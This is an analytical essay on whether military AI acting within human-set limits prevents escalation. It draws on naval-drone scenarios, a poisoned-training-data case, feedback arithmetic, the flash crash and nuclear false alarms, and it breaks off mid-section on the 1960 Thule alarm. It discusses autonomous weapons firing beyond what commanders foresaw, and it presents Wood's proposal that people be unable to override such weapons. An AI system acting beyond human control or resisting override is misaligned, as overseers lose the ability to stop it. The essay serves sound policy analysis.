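# Does acting within human-set parameters prevent escalation by delegated military AI?

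## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Delegated military AI is software that armed forces authorise to find targets, choose among them and sometimes fire, within limits that people set beforehand. For decades, simple versions such as the Aegis system on American warships and the ground-based Patriot air-defence system have been able to select and engage targets by computer. People often infer that a system that stays within its limits cannot start or widen a war that no person chose.

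A naval officer preparing an unmanned vessel to patrol a disputed strait might mark out its patrol area, program it to fire only on craft that attack it, and set it to stop after 72 hours. These settings are its *parameters*, the limits people fix before a system acts. Other parameters could include a list of permitted targets or a cap on the number of shots. Sending the vessel out is *delegation*, because it gives the vessel authority to act without a new decision from anyone. The condition that activates its authority to fire, in this case an attack by another craft, is the *delegation threshold*.

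A threshold written in an order is less clear at sea than it looks. Software receives only sensor readings, so a programmer has to turn "craft that attack it" into something a radar or camera can register, perhaps an object approaching at a certain speed. David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, and his co-author Flanagan give an example from land warfare in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted on the site QOSHE. A commander might let machines strike enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor, but require a person's confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Their list of useful limits covers geographic boundaries, time, targets, prohibited actions and the conditions for aborting. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons similarly requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and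 geographic area, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The other side can trigger some thresholds with much less than an attack. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines an unmanned naval blockade coded to engage any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. This system can fire the first shot while following every instruction. The landmine, a much older case, stays where soldiers buried it and goes off only under sufficient weight, but Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, told the military news site Task & Purpose that it is "difficult to control or recall".

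### Where the person stands

An officer ashore can have three levels of control over the patrol vessel's gun. *In the loop*, the officer must approve each use of force. *On the loop*, the vessel fires by itself and the officer can only stop it. *Out of the loop*, the officer can neither approve nor stop the firing in time, because the radio link is down or the exchange of fire is over in seconds.

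A single vessel can pass through all three positions in an afternoon, and enemy jamming can take the operator out of the loop. Petraeus and Flanagan describe unmanned systems on both sides in Ukraine that switch to onboard programming when jamming cuts the link, then continue the mission until the link returns or the mission ends.

The clearest reported case of a weapon that was out of the loop from the start also comes from Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that used AI to identify targets, struck a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker who gave the account, said that operators launch the weapon knowing that "everything will be dead" inside the zone they have picked. Kyiv has not confirmed the story, and Small Wars Journal (2026)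 notes that Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the last stage of an interception. If the account is right, the chosen area did limit the drones, but very permissively.

*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army colonel's research paper, calls the division into three positions inadequate and proposes grades of autonomy, with stricter controls at each higher grade. The State of Palestine makes a different complaint in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report that collects governments' views. A person who clicks a button without thinking about the target is formally in the loop but changes nothing, which the Palestinian submission calls "nominal human input". Both complaints point towards *meaningful human control*, which is control by people who have the information, time and power to change what the system does, all of which an officer in the loop can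 lack.

### The argument and its missing premise

In its simplest form the claim has three steps:

1. The machine has no aims of its own.
2. It does only what people authorised.
3. So any conflict that follows was a human decision.

The first step is hard to fault for a patrol vessel, which holds no grudges, has no career to protect and doesn't fear being hit. That may be an advantage in a crisis. Sacks argues that an autonomous blockade keeps individual psychology and emotion from making an encounter less predictable. He compares four arrangements and judges that the most stable is the one in which the machines reliably do what their users intended and the approaching side knows it. A fair test should grant the second step, because the claim is about machines that keep to their limits, although in practice bugs or tampering can make that step fail.

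The problem is in the third step. Suppose a foreign coastguard cutter fires a warning shot across the patrol vessel's bow. The software classifies the shot as an attack, the vessel returns fire, and the cutter sinks. The vessel was inside its area and within its 72 hours, and it fired only after the cutter had fired, so every limit held. If the officer had thought about warning shots and let the rule stand, then the officer decided to sink the cutter. Otherwise, the officer decided only on a rule that allowed the sinking.

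So the conclusion needs a further premise, that *those who set the limits foresaw what the limits permit*. They must foresee which situations will arise, how the sensors will register them, and how the other side will respond. The response is probably the hardest to foresee, because the officer's parameters do not bind the other navy.

The phrase "a human decision" obscures some of this difficulty because it can mean either that a person is answerable for the result or that a person chose it. Russia, in its submission to the United Nations, places responsibility for using such a weapon on the official who assigns its task and gives the order. Even with that official responsible, the weapon could still sink a cutter that nobody wanted sunk. Accountability may help prevent escalation by making officers more careful when they write the next set of limits, but it does not make up for what they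 failed to foresee when they wrote the first.

A better reply for a defender of the claim is that the officer needs to foresee only the worst case, not every case. If the vessel carries a single light gun, stays in a small patch of sea and shuts down after three days, it can do only modest damage, and the officer knew that when sending it out. Such tight limits do make ignorance of the particulars more tolerable, and any evidence that they keep clashes small supports the claim. However, they limit only the vessel's own fire, and a government that has lost a cutter and its crew may send a frigate. Much therefore depends on the empirical question of whether keeping one side's first use of force small also keeps the other side's response small.

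### Who defends it, and how far they go

Several governments and officers hold something close to the first two steps. In its submission to the United Nations, Russia says that people can exercise control by restricting the types of target and the time, area and scale of use, and that "direct control need not be the only option". In the same collection of submissions, the United States avoids the word "control" and says the key issue is ensuring that machines help "effectuate the intention of commanders". In March 2026 its delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons was still resisting the word and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Israel, in its 2024 submission, considers existing law sufficient and says that no requirement in international law refers to "human control" over weapons.

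Bell comes closer to a full defence. When communications fail, he would permit limited autonomous responses only under "strict, pre-programmed conditions". He argues that such governance, worked out in advance and combined with international cooperation, means the use of force "remains firmly under meaningful human control". Besides boundaries, he requires that operators understand the situation, can interpret the system and can intervene.

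These four mostly discuss how forces fight once a war has begun, and above all whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians. None of them claims that a bounded system could not start a war. That stronger claim extends their position, and it would be unfair to attribute it to them.

The missing premise, foresight, is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the United Nations that the law of war requires users of weapons to be able to "anticipate, control and limit" their effects. Israel says foreseeability and predictability may matter in applying the law but are not primary rules of it. The UN report's list of what states regard as the elements of human control includes limits on tasks, targets, duration, area and scale. It also includes sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings, room for judgement, and the ability to change the mission or switch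 the system off. By that list, an officer who sets good limits and then loses contact with the system has kept only part of human control.

Petraeus and Flanagan favour delegating to military AI, which makes their warning about escalation especially useful here. They expect the side that waits for human approval to lose, and they want commanders to focus on programming limits in advance. But they also warn that if one side's machines strike at machine speed, the other's automated defences may strike back just as fast, and within minutes both could be in "an escalated exchange that no human commander intended or authorized". They blame speed "without adequate governance", so a defender of the claim can fairly answer that better limits would solve the problem. Either way, they would leave the decision about when to escalate to humans. In March 2026 they complained that the United States had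 no dedicated force for unmanned systems. By October the Pentagon had an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Petraeus praised while calling for much faster change (Livingstone 2026, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*).

### Starting a war, widening a war

Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for years when the drones were used at Bakhmut. If the patrol vessel in the disputed strait fires, its first shot may be the first between two states at peace. That would be a *resort to force*, a state's first use of armed force against another. A separate body of law, the United Nations Charter, governs it, banning force in general but allowing self-defence. Widening a war means bringing in new weapons, places or countries after fighting has begun. A limit that works well against one of these dangers may work badly against the other. For example,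 "Fire only on enemy tanks in this corridor" makes sense when everyone knows who the enemy is, but in peacetime the hard part is deciding whether there is an enemy at all.

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. The first is *automated self-defence*, in which a system has authority to respond to an attack, or a sign of one, without a new human decision. Examples include underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate, and automatic responses to cyberattacks. A state could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine this way. In the second, AI predicts what an adversary will do or recommends a course of action, but leaders make the final decision. Erskine and Miller think more direct use of AI in such decisions is imminent, but they concede that this is still speculation, informed by what has happened in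 other fields.

If a system only advises and a president orders the strike, a person did decide, so step three is true almost by definition. The concern is then the quality of the decision. Leaders may defer to the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias, and Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that a human in the loop does not remove the pitfalls of AI-enabled weapons. Automated self-defence is a harder test of the claim, because limits must take the place of a leader's judgement. Governments have so far declined to rely on limits alone for nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller describe an apparent international consensus that a person must remain in the loop, including an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024.

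Escalation that nobody wanted also comes in two kinds. Sacks calls it *accidental* when it grows out of an unintended event, and *inadvertent* when one side acts intentionally but does not expect the other to find the act escalatory. Suppose the patrol vessel's radar mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, which is a *false alarm* (a warning of an attack that is not happening), and the vessel fires on the nearest ship. Any fighting that follows is accidental escalation. If the officer instead sends out ten such vessels as a precaution, and the neighbouring state takes them for the start of a blockade and attacks, the escalation is inadvertent, and it happens without any malfunction. Better sensors and more testing would help prevent the false alarm but would do little to prevent the second case, because there one government misjudged how another would see its actions. Step three needs no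 extra premise only when escalation is deliberate, meaning that someone orders it knowing what it will lead to.

### Four questions to put to each case

Researchers have not settled whether automated systems make escalation more likely. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, Schaus and Johnson found the effect still unclear in 2018, while the research organisation CNA judged in a later report that such systems were likely to be escalatory, on largely conceptual grounds and without empirical cases. It is therefore worth examining cases and experiments one at a time, asking the same questions of each.

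1. Did the system stay within its limits? If it broke them, the case shows that engineering fails, which nobody denies, and leaves the claim untouched.
2. Was there a real attack? If there was, someone on the other side chose to use force. That does not clear the system, since a reply much larger than the attack can turn a skirmish into a war.
3. Did force follow? A false alarm that leads to nothing is a near miss, and the reason it led to nothing matters.
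4. What stopped it? The answer might be a limit, a person, the restraint of the other side, or luck.

The answer to the first question depends on how we treat sensor errors. Suppose the vessel's rule is to fire only on attackers, and it fires because its radar identifies birds as a missile. The fairer reading is that a system stays within its limits if it does what its rules direct on the readings its sensors supply, so the vessel has kept to its rule. On a stricter reading it has broken the rule, since nobody attacked. But then every false alarm would count as a breach, and the claim would hold only because "within its limits" had come to mean "never mistaken", which no officer can guarantee when the vessel leaves port.

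On that reading, the clearest evidence against the claim is a case where the system kept within its limits and force followed even though no attack was under way. The clearest evidence for it is a case where trouble began and a parameter ended it, because the time ran out, the target lay outside the area, or an ambiguous signal did not meet the threshold. If a person ended the trouble by ignoring the procedure, the credit belongs to that person. The historical record will tend to make limits look worse than they are, because a disaster produces an inquiry, while a patrol on which the limits worked leaves little trace in any archive. Experiments are less prone to this bias, since researchers can count the calm runs along with the violent ones.

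## Theory: how systems that keep to their rules can still start a fight

Theorists have described hypothetical cases of the kind that would count most against the claim, in which every system stays within its limits and force follows anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) borrows one from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian soldiers patrol their snowy border, each patrol accompanied by a tracked robot with a machine gun. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires a rifle. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack. In less than a second, both robots open fire, leaving a dozen soldiers dead or injured.

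In that story, the conflict starts only if something goes wrong. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House legal adviser, later devised three scenarios with armed underwater vehicles, one of which involves no malfunction or human error.

### Three encounters under water

Two of the scenarios involve the same fleet of vehicles, which State A keeps at sea indefinitely with authority to launch missiles at the source of any attack, or imminent threat of attack, on the country.

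In the *flawed* version, the fleet has passed the navy's usual tests. Two warships from State B then cross State A's territorial sea, as international law allows, and the vehicles classify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The cause might be poor training data, weak testing, software that reacts too readily to possible threats, or waters that nobody had prepared the vehicles for, and the developers might never find out which.

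In the *poisoned* version, State B secretly corrupts the data used to train State A's vehicles to recognise threats. The vehicles mistake a 1,000-passenger cruise ship from neighbouring State C for a warship about to attack. They fire on the ship and on a naval operations centre in State C, giving State C good reason to blame State A for an attack that State B caused.

A defender of the claim can answer both examples. Poisoning is sabotage, and the claim concerns systems that work as their owners intended, so the remedy is better security. The flawed fleet is harder to answer, because a vehicle that fires when its software detects an attack has followed its rule, even if the software is wrong. Still, Deeks thinks tougher testing should have caught the error, and engineers could fix it without changing any limits.

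The competing version is much harder to answer. State A and State B each build a fleet in isolation and test it in seemingly realistic conditions, but neither anticipates meeting another country's unmanned vehicles. The two fleets meet just outside State A's territorial sea.

1. **Sonar.** State A's vehicles move slowly closer and use active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, to record the strangers' electronic signatures and weapons. Their rule is to gather information on unknown vehicles. Reading that rule alone, State A's designer would expect some useful recordings.
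2. **Jamming.** State B's vehicles have a rule to drown out any adversary's active sonar with noise, and they do so. State B's designer would expect the other side to learn nothing and perhaps leave. Nothing in State B's rules suggests that anyone would shoot because of noise.
3. **Warning shots.** State A's vehicles have a rule to treat jamming as hostile and to fire warning shots near its source. State A's designer could foresee this step if somebody jammed the sonar, and might think it mild. The US Navy's own handbook says that warning shots are not a use of force.
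4. **Missiles.** State B's vehicles have a rule to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction. They fire a missile at each of State A's vehicles and sink them all.

Better sensors would not have changed the outcome, because the sonar and the shots were both identified correctly. State A's rules allowed nothing worse than a warning shot, and State B's allowed missiles only against someone who had fired first. Only someone who read both sets of rules together could see how a sonar pulse could lead to a sinking, and rival navies do not usually show each other their rules.

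The scenario also bears on the argument that an officer needs to foresee only the worst case. State A restricted its fire to shots meant to miss, which is about as tight a limit as a navy can set, but this did not limit the response.

Even so, a change to any one of the four rules would have broken the chain. Deeks suggests that jamming was a poor trigger for gunfire because it isn't very threatening. She also suggests that each state should have tested its vehicles against mock adversaries and made them slower to react to other machines. She thinks such a clash might have counted as unforeseeable in 2015 but no longer does. Testing should work against opponents that resemble the mock ones, but the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer doubt that it can go much further. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they argue that the nature of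 military conflict prevents anyone from testing such interactions beforehand.

The two states are also not yet at war. No sailor has died, and the shooting ended because State A had no vehicles left to shoot. Machines have resorted to force without anyone choosing it, but whether a war follows depends on how the two governments react to the loss of some equipment.

### The arithmetic of answering back

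Each of Deeks's competing fleets eventually responds to an action with a harsher one. Escalation can also occur when both sides have orders to respond in kind.

Suppose that each system replies to incoming fire with a fixed multiple of the fire it registers. State A's multiple is r_A and State B's is r_B. If State A fires F shots, State B replies with r_B × F, and State A answers that with r_A × r_B × F. One full exchange has multiplied the force by r_A × r_B, which is the *interaction gain*. After n exchanges the force is

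F × (r_A × r_B)^n

The force each side uses grows if the gain is above 1, dies away if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1.

Two systems with orders to answer one for one should therefore have a gain of 1. But suppose both overestimate incoming fire by 20%. State A fires 10 shots, State B registers 12 and fires 12, and State A registers 14.4 and fires 14.4. The gain per full exchange is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so after six full exchanges State A's 10 shots have grown to about 89. Both systems have obeyed the one-for-one rule throughout, but each side's log would show the other answering with more shots than it received.

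Speed determines whether people can step in before the force has grown, although it does not appear in the formula. The six exchanges take a minute if each lasts ten seconds, but six days if each lasts a day, and somebody would probably notice and change the rule in that time.

The obvious remedy is to answer with less. If both systems reply with 80% of what they register, each reply is only 96% of the fire that arrived, even if both still overestimate by 20%, and the exchange fades. One side can also do this alone, but it has to make up for the other side's errors as well as its own. Against an opponent that answers one for one and overestimates by 20%, State A would have to reply with less than 70% of what it registers. Against one that answers two for one with the same error, it would have to reply with less than 35%. State A cannot work out the right percentage without knowing State B's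 rule and how much State B's sensors overestimate, so this remedy also depends on the missing premise about foresight.

An exchange grows when the systems consistently overestimate. Random errors don't usually have this effect. If each system overestimated by 20% half the time and underestimated by 20% the other half, a typical exchange would slowly shrink, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. But armed forces that fear missing a real attack more than they fear a false alarm have a reason to set their sensors to overestimate.

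A ceiling on one side's fire can limit both sides. Suppose State A's vehicle may fire at most 30 shots in any one reply. Its fire climbs to 30 and stays there, while State B, still overestimating by 20%, levels off at 36. This supports the claim, but it depends on State B responding in proportion, which the fleet that answered warning shots with missiles did not do.

Even with a ceiling on each reply, the two sides could go on trading 30 shots for 36 until something else stopped them. A limit on State A's total shots would end its part in the exchange. With 100 shots in all, it would run out during its fifth burst.

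If State A has twenty such vehicles, the limit of 100 shots per vehicle allows the fleet 2,000. If every vehicle treats a shot at any of them as an attack and answers one for one, a single incoming shot draws twenty in return. The fleet's multiple is therefore 20, although each vehicle's is still 1. Two fleets like this would have an interaction gain of 400 until the shot limits began to restrict their fire. Swarms can be much larger. Altmann and Sauer mention an October 2016 demonstration in which the Pentagon flew 103 small drones together.

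An officer can solve part of this by setting a limit on the fleet's total shots and dividing it among the vehicles beforehand, say five shots for each of the twenty. This rule needs no radio link, so it still works when communications are jammed. But it no longer caps the total number of shots fired in the area when another commander sends a second fleet into the same waters with its own limit.

### Richardson's arms race

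The same condition appears in a much older model. Lewis Richardson, who was trying to explain the causes of the world wars, described an arms race between two countries with a pair of equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give them as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, a and b measure how much the expense of its own weapons holds it back, and g and h stand for hostility that exists regardless of weapons. The race settles down if ab is greater than kl, which Faria and Martynyuk describe as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

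Dividing both sides of the condition by ab gives (k/a) × (l/b) < 1. The ratio k/a is the amount of armament the first country eventually adds for each unit the second one holds, so it corresponds to r_A, and l/b corresponds to r_B. Richardson's arms race is therefore stable when its interaction gain is below 1. As with the shots, neither country can tell from its own constants whether the race will settle. His race settles at a level above zero if the countries are hostile, whereas an exchange of fire with a gain below 1 fades out.

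Faria and Martynyuk add a time lag between one side's action and the other's response. They prove that even when ab exceeds kl, a long enough lag makes armament levels oscillate instead of settling, and that the critical lag is a third of what Hill had calculated earlier. This is a modest argument for fast machines, since a slow reaction can itself be destabilising. But the lag in their equations also delays each country's self-restraint, and it is meant to represent things like parliamentary debates and factory construction. A pause in which an officer telephones the other side differs from this lag because the officer may then change the rule.

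In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith finds the Richardson model useful for organising thought about many kinds of action and reaction, but says that nobody can estimate or test it without first interpreting what its terms refer to. The interaction gain has the same weakness. It shows what to measure, but gives no value of r for any actual weapon, and the fire of real weapons does not all fall on a single scale.

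### A market that kept its rules

Rivals' automated systems have been responding to each other in commerce for years, and sometimes these interactions escalate out of control. Altmann and Sauer describe an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. The price rose for weeks before one of the sellers stepped in, and nobody bought the book.

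The "flash crash" in the American stock market on 6 May 2010 happened much faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from a joint report on it by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's parameter was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

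A limit that depends on its surroundings can loosen when conditions get worse. In a calm market, a 9% limit would keep the seller to a small share of trading. But the program's own sales added to the volume, as did everyone who bought those contracts and quickly sold them on, and more volume raised the quota for the next minute. If each contract sold led to more than about eleven trades within the minute, the 9% rule would trigger more than one further sale, which is an interaction gain above 1. During the crash, trading volume per minute ran at nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the rule allowed nearly eight times as many sales.

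The E-Mini fell 5.1% in a little over thirteen minutes. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-Mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The selling program was only one contributor to the crash. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, while FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts net sales by all "fundamental" sellers, a group that includes the mutual fund, at about 80,000. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price. Later that month CME Group (2010), which runs the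 exchange, told a Senate committee that its markets had "functioned properly", which may well have been true by the exchange's own rules.

The five-second pause is good evidence for the claim. People had set it up in advance, and it ended the fall in the E-Mini without anyone having to make a decision at the time. But it applied only to the E-Mini, much like a ceiling on one vehicle in a fleet. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had started. Regulators responded with a wider limit. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the new rule stopped trading in a stock for five minutes on every American exchange if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

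A pause also works best when the trading itself is the only cause of the trouble. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might not be enough if a big news event were moving the market. Similarly, a pause would help two fleets that had misread each other, but it would do much less if one of them really were attacking.

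Most differences between markets and war suggest that escalation would be harder to stop in war. The exchange could halt all trading in the E-Mini because every order passed through its computers. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority above the two sides. A navy can pause only its own vehicles, and it may lose them if the other side keeps firing. A falling price also attracts bargain hunters, whose buying pushes it back up, but nothing similar counteracts a growing barrage. On the other hand, trading programs deal with strangers all day, while armed fleets meet much less often and commanders can keep them apart. The flash crash shows that programs can follow their rules and still produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is not evidence of how often weapons would do so.

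### When the claim does hold

The rules in these examples mostly say when a system should act, or how much. Such rules fail when the system misreads its surroundings or when someone else responds out of proportion. A designer can avoid both problems by restricting which actions the system can take. The claim that acting within human-set parameters prevents escalation holds if, whatever the sensors report, the system is never permitted to do something another state would treat as an attack.

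Under that condition, a false alarm or poisoned data may waste ammunition, but it cannot cause an attack on anyone. State A's underwater vehicles don't meet the condition because they can fire warning shots, which State B's vehicles had orders to treat as an attack. Had State A's vehicles been unarmed, the encounter would have produced a lot of underwater noise but no fight. The designer still has to know what other states regard as an attack, but that takes far less foresight than predicting how every possible encounter will unfold.

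Missile interceptors are the most promising existing candidates. Altmann and Sauer describe automatic defences that are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at objects, not people, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight parameters. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) likewise say in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* that the automated systems now in use tend to be fixed and to react only to incoming threats.

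If a false alarm launches an interceptor that can hit only incoming missiles over open sea, it falls in the water and no other country loses anything. Two countries that own only such interceptors cannot escalate against each other. However many they launch, none of the fire lands on the other side, so the interaction gain is zero. For this kind of weapon, the claim that acting within human-set parameters prevents escalation is right, and nobody has to predict the circumstances for it to hold.

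The limit in "can hit nothing except" has to be built into the hardware, though. A missile fast enough to catch another missile may also be able to bring down an airliner. If only a target list prevents that, safety again depends on the sensors identifying the object correctly. The interceptor also has to come down somewhere harmless, which is harder to arrange near a crowded border.

Many of the automated functions armed forces want fail the test outright. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced defences already target the source of incoming fire. Deeks and colleagues expect machine learning to make automated self-defence possible in many more settings, including through systems that draw on a country's entire armed forces and can launch counter-attacks. They draw the same distinction between cyber defences. To their knowledge, most only block intruders or disconnect themselves, which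 passes the test. A program authorised to "hack back" and disable the attacker's machines may fail it, especially if it targets the wrong machines.

### Could such weapons help avoid war?

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (2022), Nathan Wood of Ghent University argues that armed forces can give autonomous weapons wider authority than this and still make war less likely. He asks what would have happened if Ukraine had lined its border with autonomous anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons before Russia's 2022 invasion. Ukraine could have placed them twenty kilometres back and had them check their position by GPS, so that a lost Russian patrol would be in no danger. It could also have published the rule they followed. An army that then drove into their range would have only itself to blame, like soldiers who walk into a clearly marked minefield.

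Wood would even consider making it impossible for people to override the weapons. A state known to fear escalation invites threats, because its rival expects it to give way. If nobody can override the weapons, the rival has to assume they will respond.

Publishing the rule addresses the problem between the two underwater fleets, where neither side knew what would make the other shoot. Wood's border also nearly meets the condition for the claim, since a state can hardly present fire on its tanks twenty kilometres inside another country as an attack on itself. But the plan needs accurate positioning, and jammers can block or falsify GPS signals. It also needs a border that both sides accept, and a disputed strait may not contain twenty kilometres of water that clearly belong to anyone. Without an override, nobody could stop the weapons from attacking an aircraft they had misidentified.

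Wood's main case concerns countries that want to help the victim of an invasion. NATO members feared that sending troops to Ukraine would widen the war, but they sent advanced arms without widening it, and Wood expects the same of most autonomous weapons. Russia could announce that it would treat such deliveries as equivalent to sending soldiers. Wood thinks this unlikely for simple systems, because a state with that policy would risk being drawn into wars by its own arms sales. In this case, people decide both whether to send the weapons and how to react, so it provides little evidence about what the machines might start by themselves.

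In *The Automation of Authority*, the philosopher Donovan Phillips (2021) suggests that machines might be more reluctant to fight than governments are. According to Phillips, a system programmed to treat force as a last resort might rarely begin hostilities, and it is hard to imagine a competent one starting the Iraq War. This is a strong version of the claim that parameters prevent escalation, because the parameter itself would forbid the escalation people fear. But to apply it, a machine would have to judge whether diplomacy had failed, which radar and sonar cannot measure.

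Phillips also asks who has gone to war if such a system starts a conflict that its government never foresaw. The state gave the system its authority in advance, so it may be answerable for the war without having chosen it. Phillips is not satisfied with saying that the state has gone to war, because the citizens in whose name the machine fights had no chance to veto that particular war.

James Johnson, a scholar of international relations, worries more about how a rival will see the weapons. Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) builds on the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, partly because many weapons suit both defence and attack. Johnson expects this to be most dangerous between nuclear powers, because one may deploy a conventional weapon for defence and the other may see it as a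 threat to its nuclear forces. The threatened state's angry response may then look unprovoked, and fast-moving events leave less time to clear up the misunderstanding.

Johnson also takes up the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder," which had 44 rungs ranging from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. Johnson thinks AI adds new rungs and creates shortcuts both up and down, so two states may disagree about which rung they are on. State A's warning shots illustrate this, because State A considered them a signal short of force, while State B's vehicles had orders to treat them as an attack.

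Wood's answer to Johnson would presumably be to publish the rules so that no one has to guess them. Altmann and Sauer give a good reason to doubt that this is enough. Autonomy is largely a matter of software, perhaps little more than a box to tick on a screen, so a state could change it back within minutes of an inspection. Although soldiers can see that a minefield has not moved, they cannot see whether last night's update moved the twenty-kilometre line to five. A published rule reassures a neighbour only if the neighbour believes it, and in a crisis the neighbour probably won't. This seems to me the weakest point in Wood's plan.

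Altmann and Sauer, who both belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of military robots, describe a bleaker scenario in which two swarms face each other at close range in a crisis. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a split second or risk destruction before it can fire. A sudden move by the other side, a simple malfunction, or sun glint that the software misclassifies as a rocket flame could start the shooting. They add that swarms would be cheap and hard to stop, which gives leaders a reason to strike first on purpose. They accept that this kind of escalation need not occur when only one side has such weapons.

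Wood replies that this objection concerns two rivals on the brink of war, while the main argument is about helping a country already under attack. That is a fair reply for arms deliveries, but the border plan is meant for rivals on the brink. Wood acknowledges the danger there, citing a RAND war game in which systems fired automatically in response to a missile strike meant only as a demonstration. The danger also depends heavily on what the swarms are allowed to do when they detect a possible attack. Altmann and Sauer mention evasion as well as counter-attack, and if a swarm could only evade, the sun glint would cause a harmless false alarm.

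*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes such predictions as untested and offers a reason to doubt them: wars are rare, so a system that learns from past events should treat war as an unlikely explanation for an ambiguous move. That is a reasonable hope for software that estimates what a rival is about to do, but it doesn't apply to a vehicle with a fixed order to answer jamming with gunfire, which makes no such estimate.

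## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Nuclear early-warning systems detect missiles in flight, so that a government learns of an attack before the warheads land. They have raised false alarms since 1960, and these alarms are probably the longest record of machines being used to determine whether an attack has begun. None of the computers in the five best-known cases had authority to launch anything, so the cases can't show a delegated system starting a war. But the surviving documents are detailed enough to work out, sometimes to the minute, what the computers would have done if a government had let them fire under a rule such as "retaliate if the warning is confirmed".

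### How a warning reaches a president

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a run of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives a good public description of the American system. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and software compares it with the heat of earlier Soviet missiles. Ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Because the satellites detect heat and the radars detect solid objects, a single natural event should not fool both.

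In 1980, the data went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center, and a backup in Maryland. The satellites and the radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers processed it and sent the results to the other three.

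A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history with declassified documents, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the big northern radars gave about 15. The radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning for missiles fired from submarines off the coast. Officers had to assess a warning quickly enough to leave the president time to respond. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

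The assessment took place in conference calls at three levels. Duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference* about anything unusual. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in senior officers and began steps to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would bring in the president.

By 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch missiles while Soviet missiles were still in the air. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, objected in a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2019) later published. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this, and pointed out that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

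Much depends on what "confirmed" means in the rule. A programmer could write it in at least three ways:

- **High confidence:** the warning system itself rates an attack as nearly certain.
- **Matching screens:** more than one command post displays an attack.
- **Two sensors:** a satellite and a radar each register missiles.

### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, the new warning radar at Thule in Greenland mistook the moon rising over Norway for a massive Soviet attack. It reported the attack with 99.9% certainty (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

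A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, its computer can match the echo to the wrong pulse and calculate a distance that is far too short.

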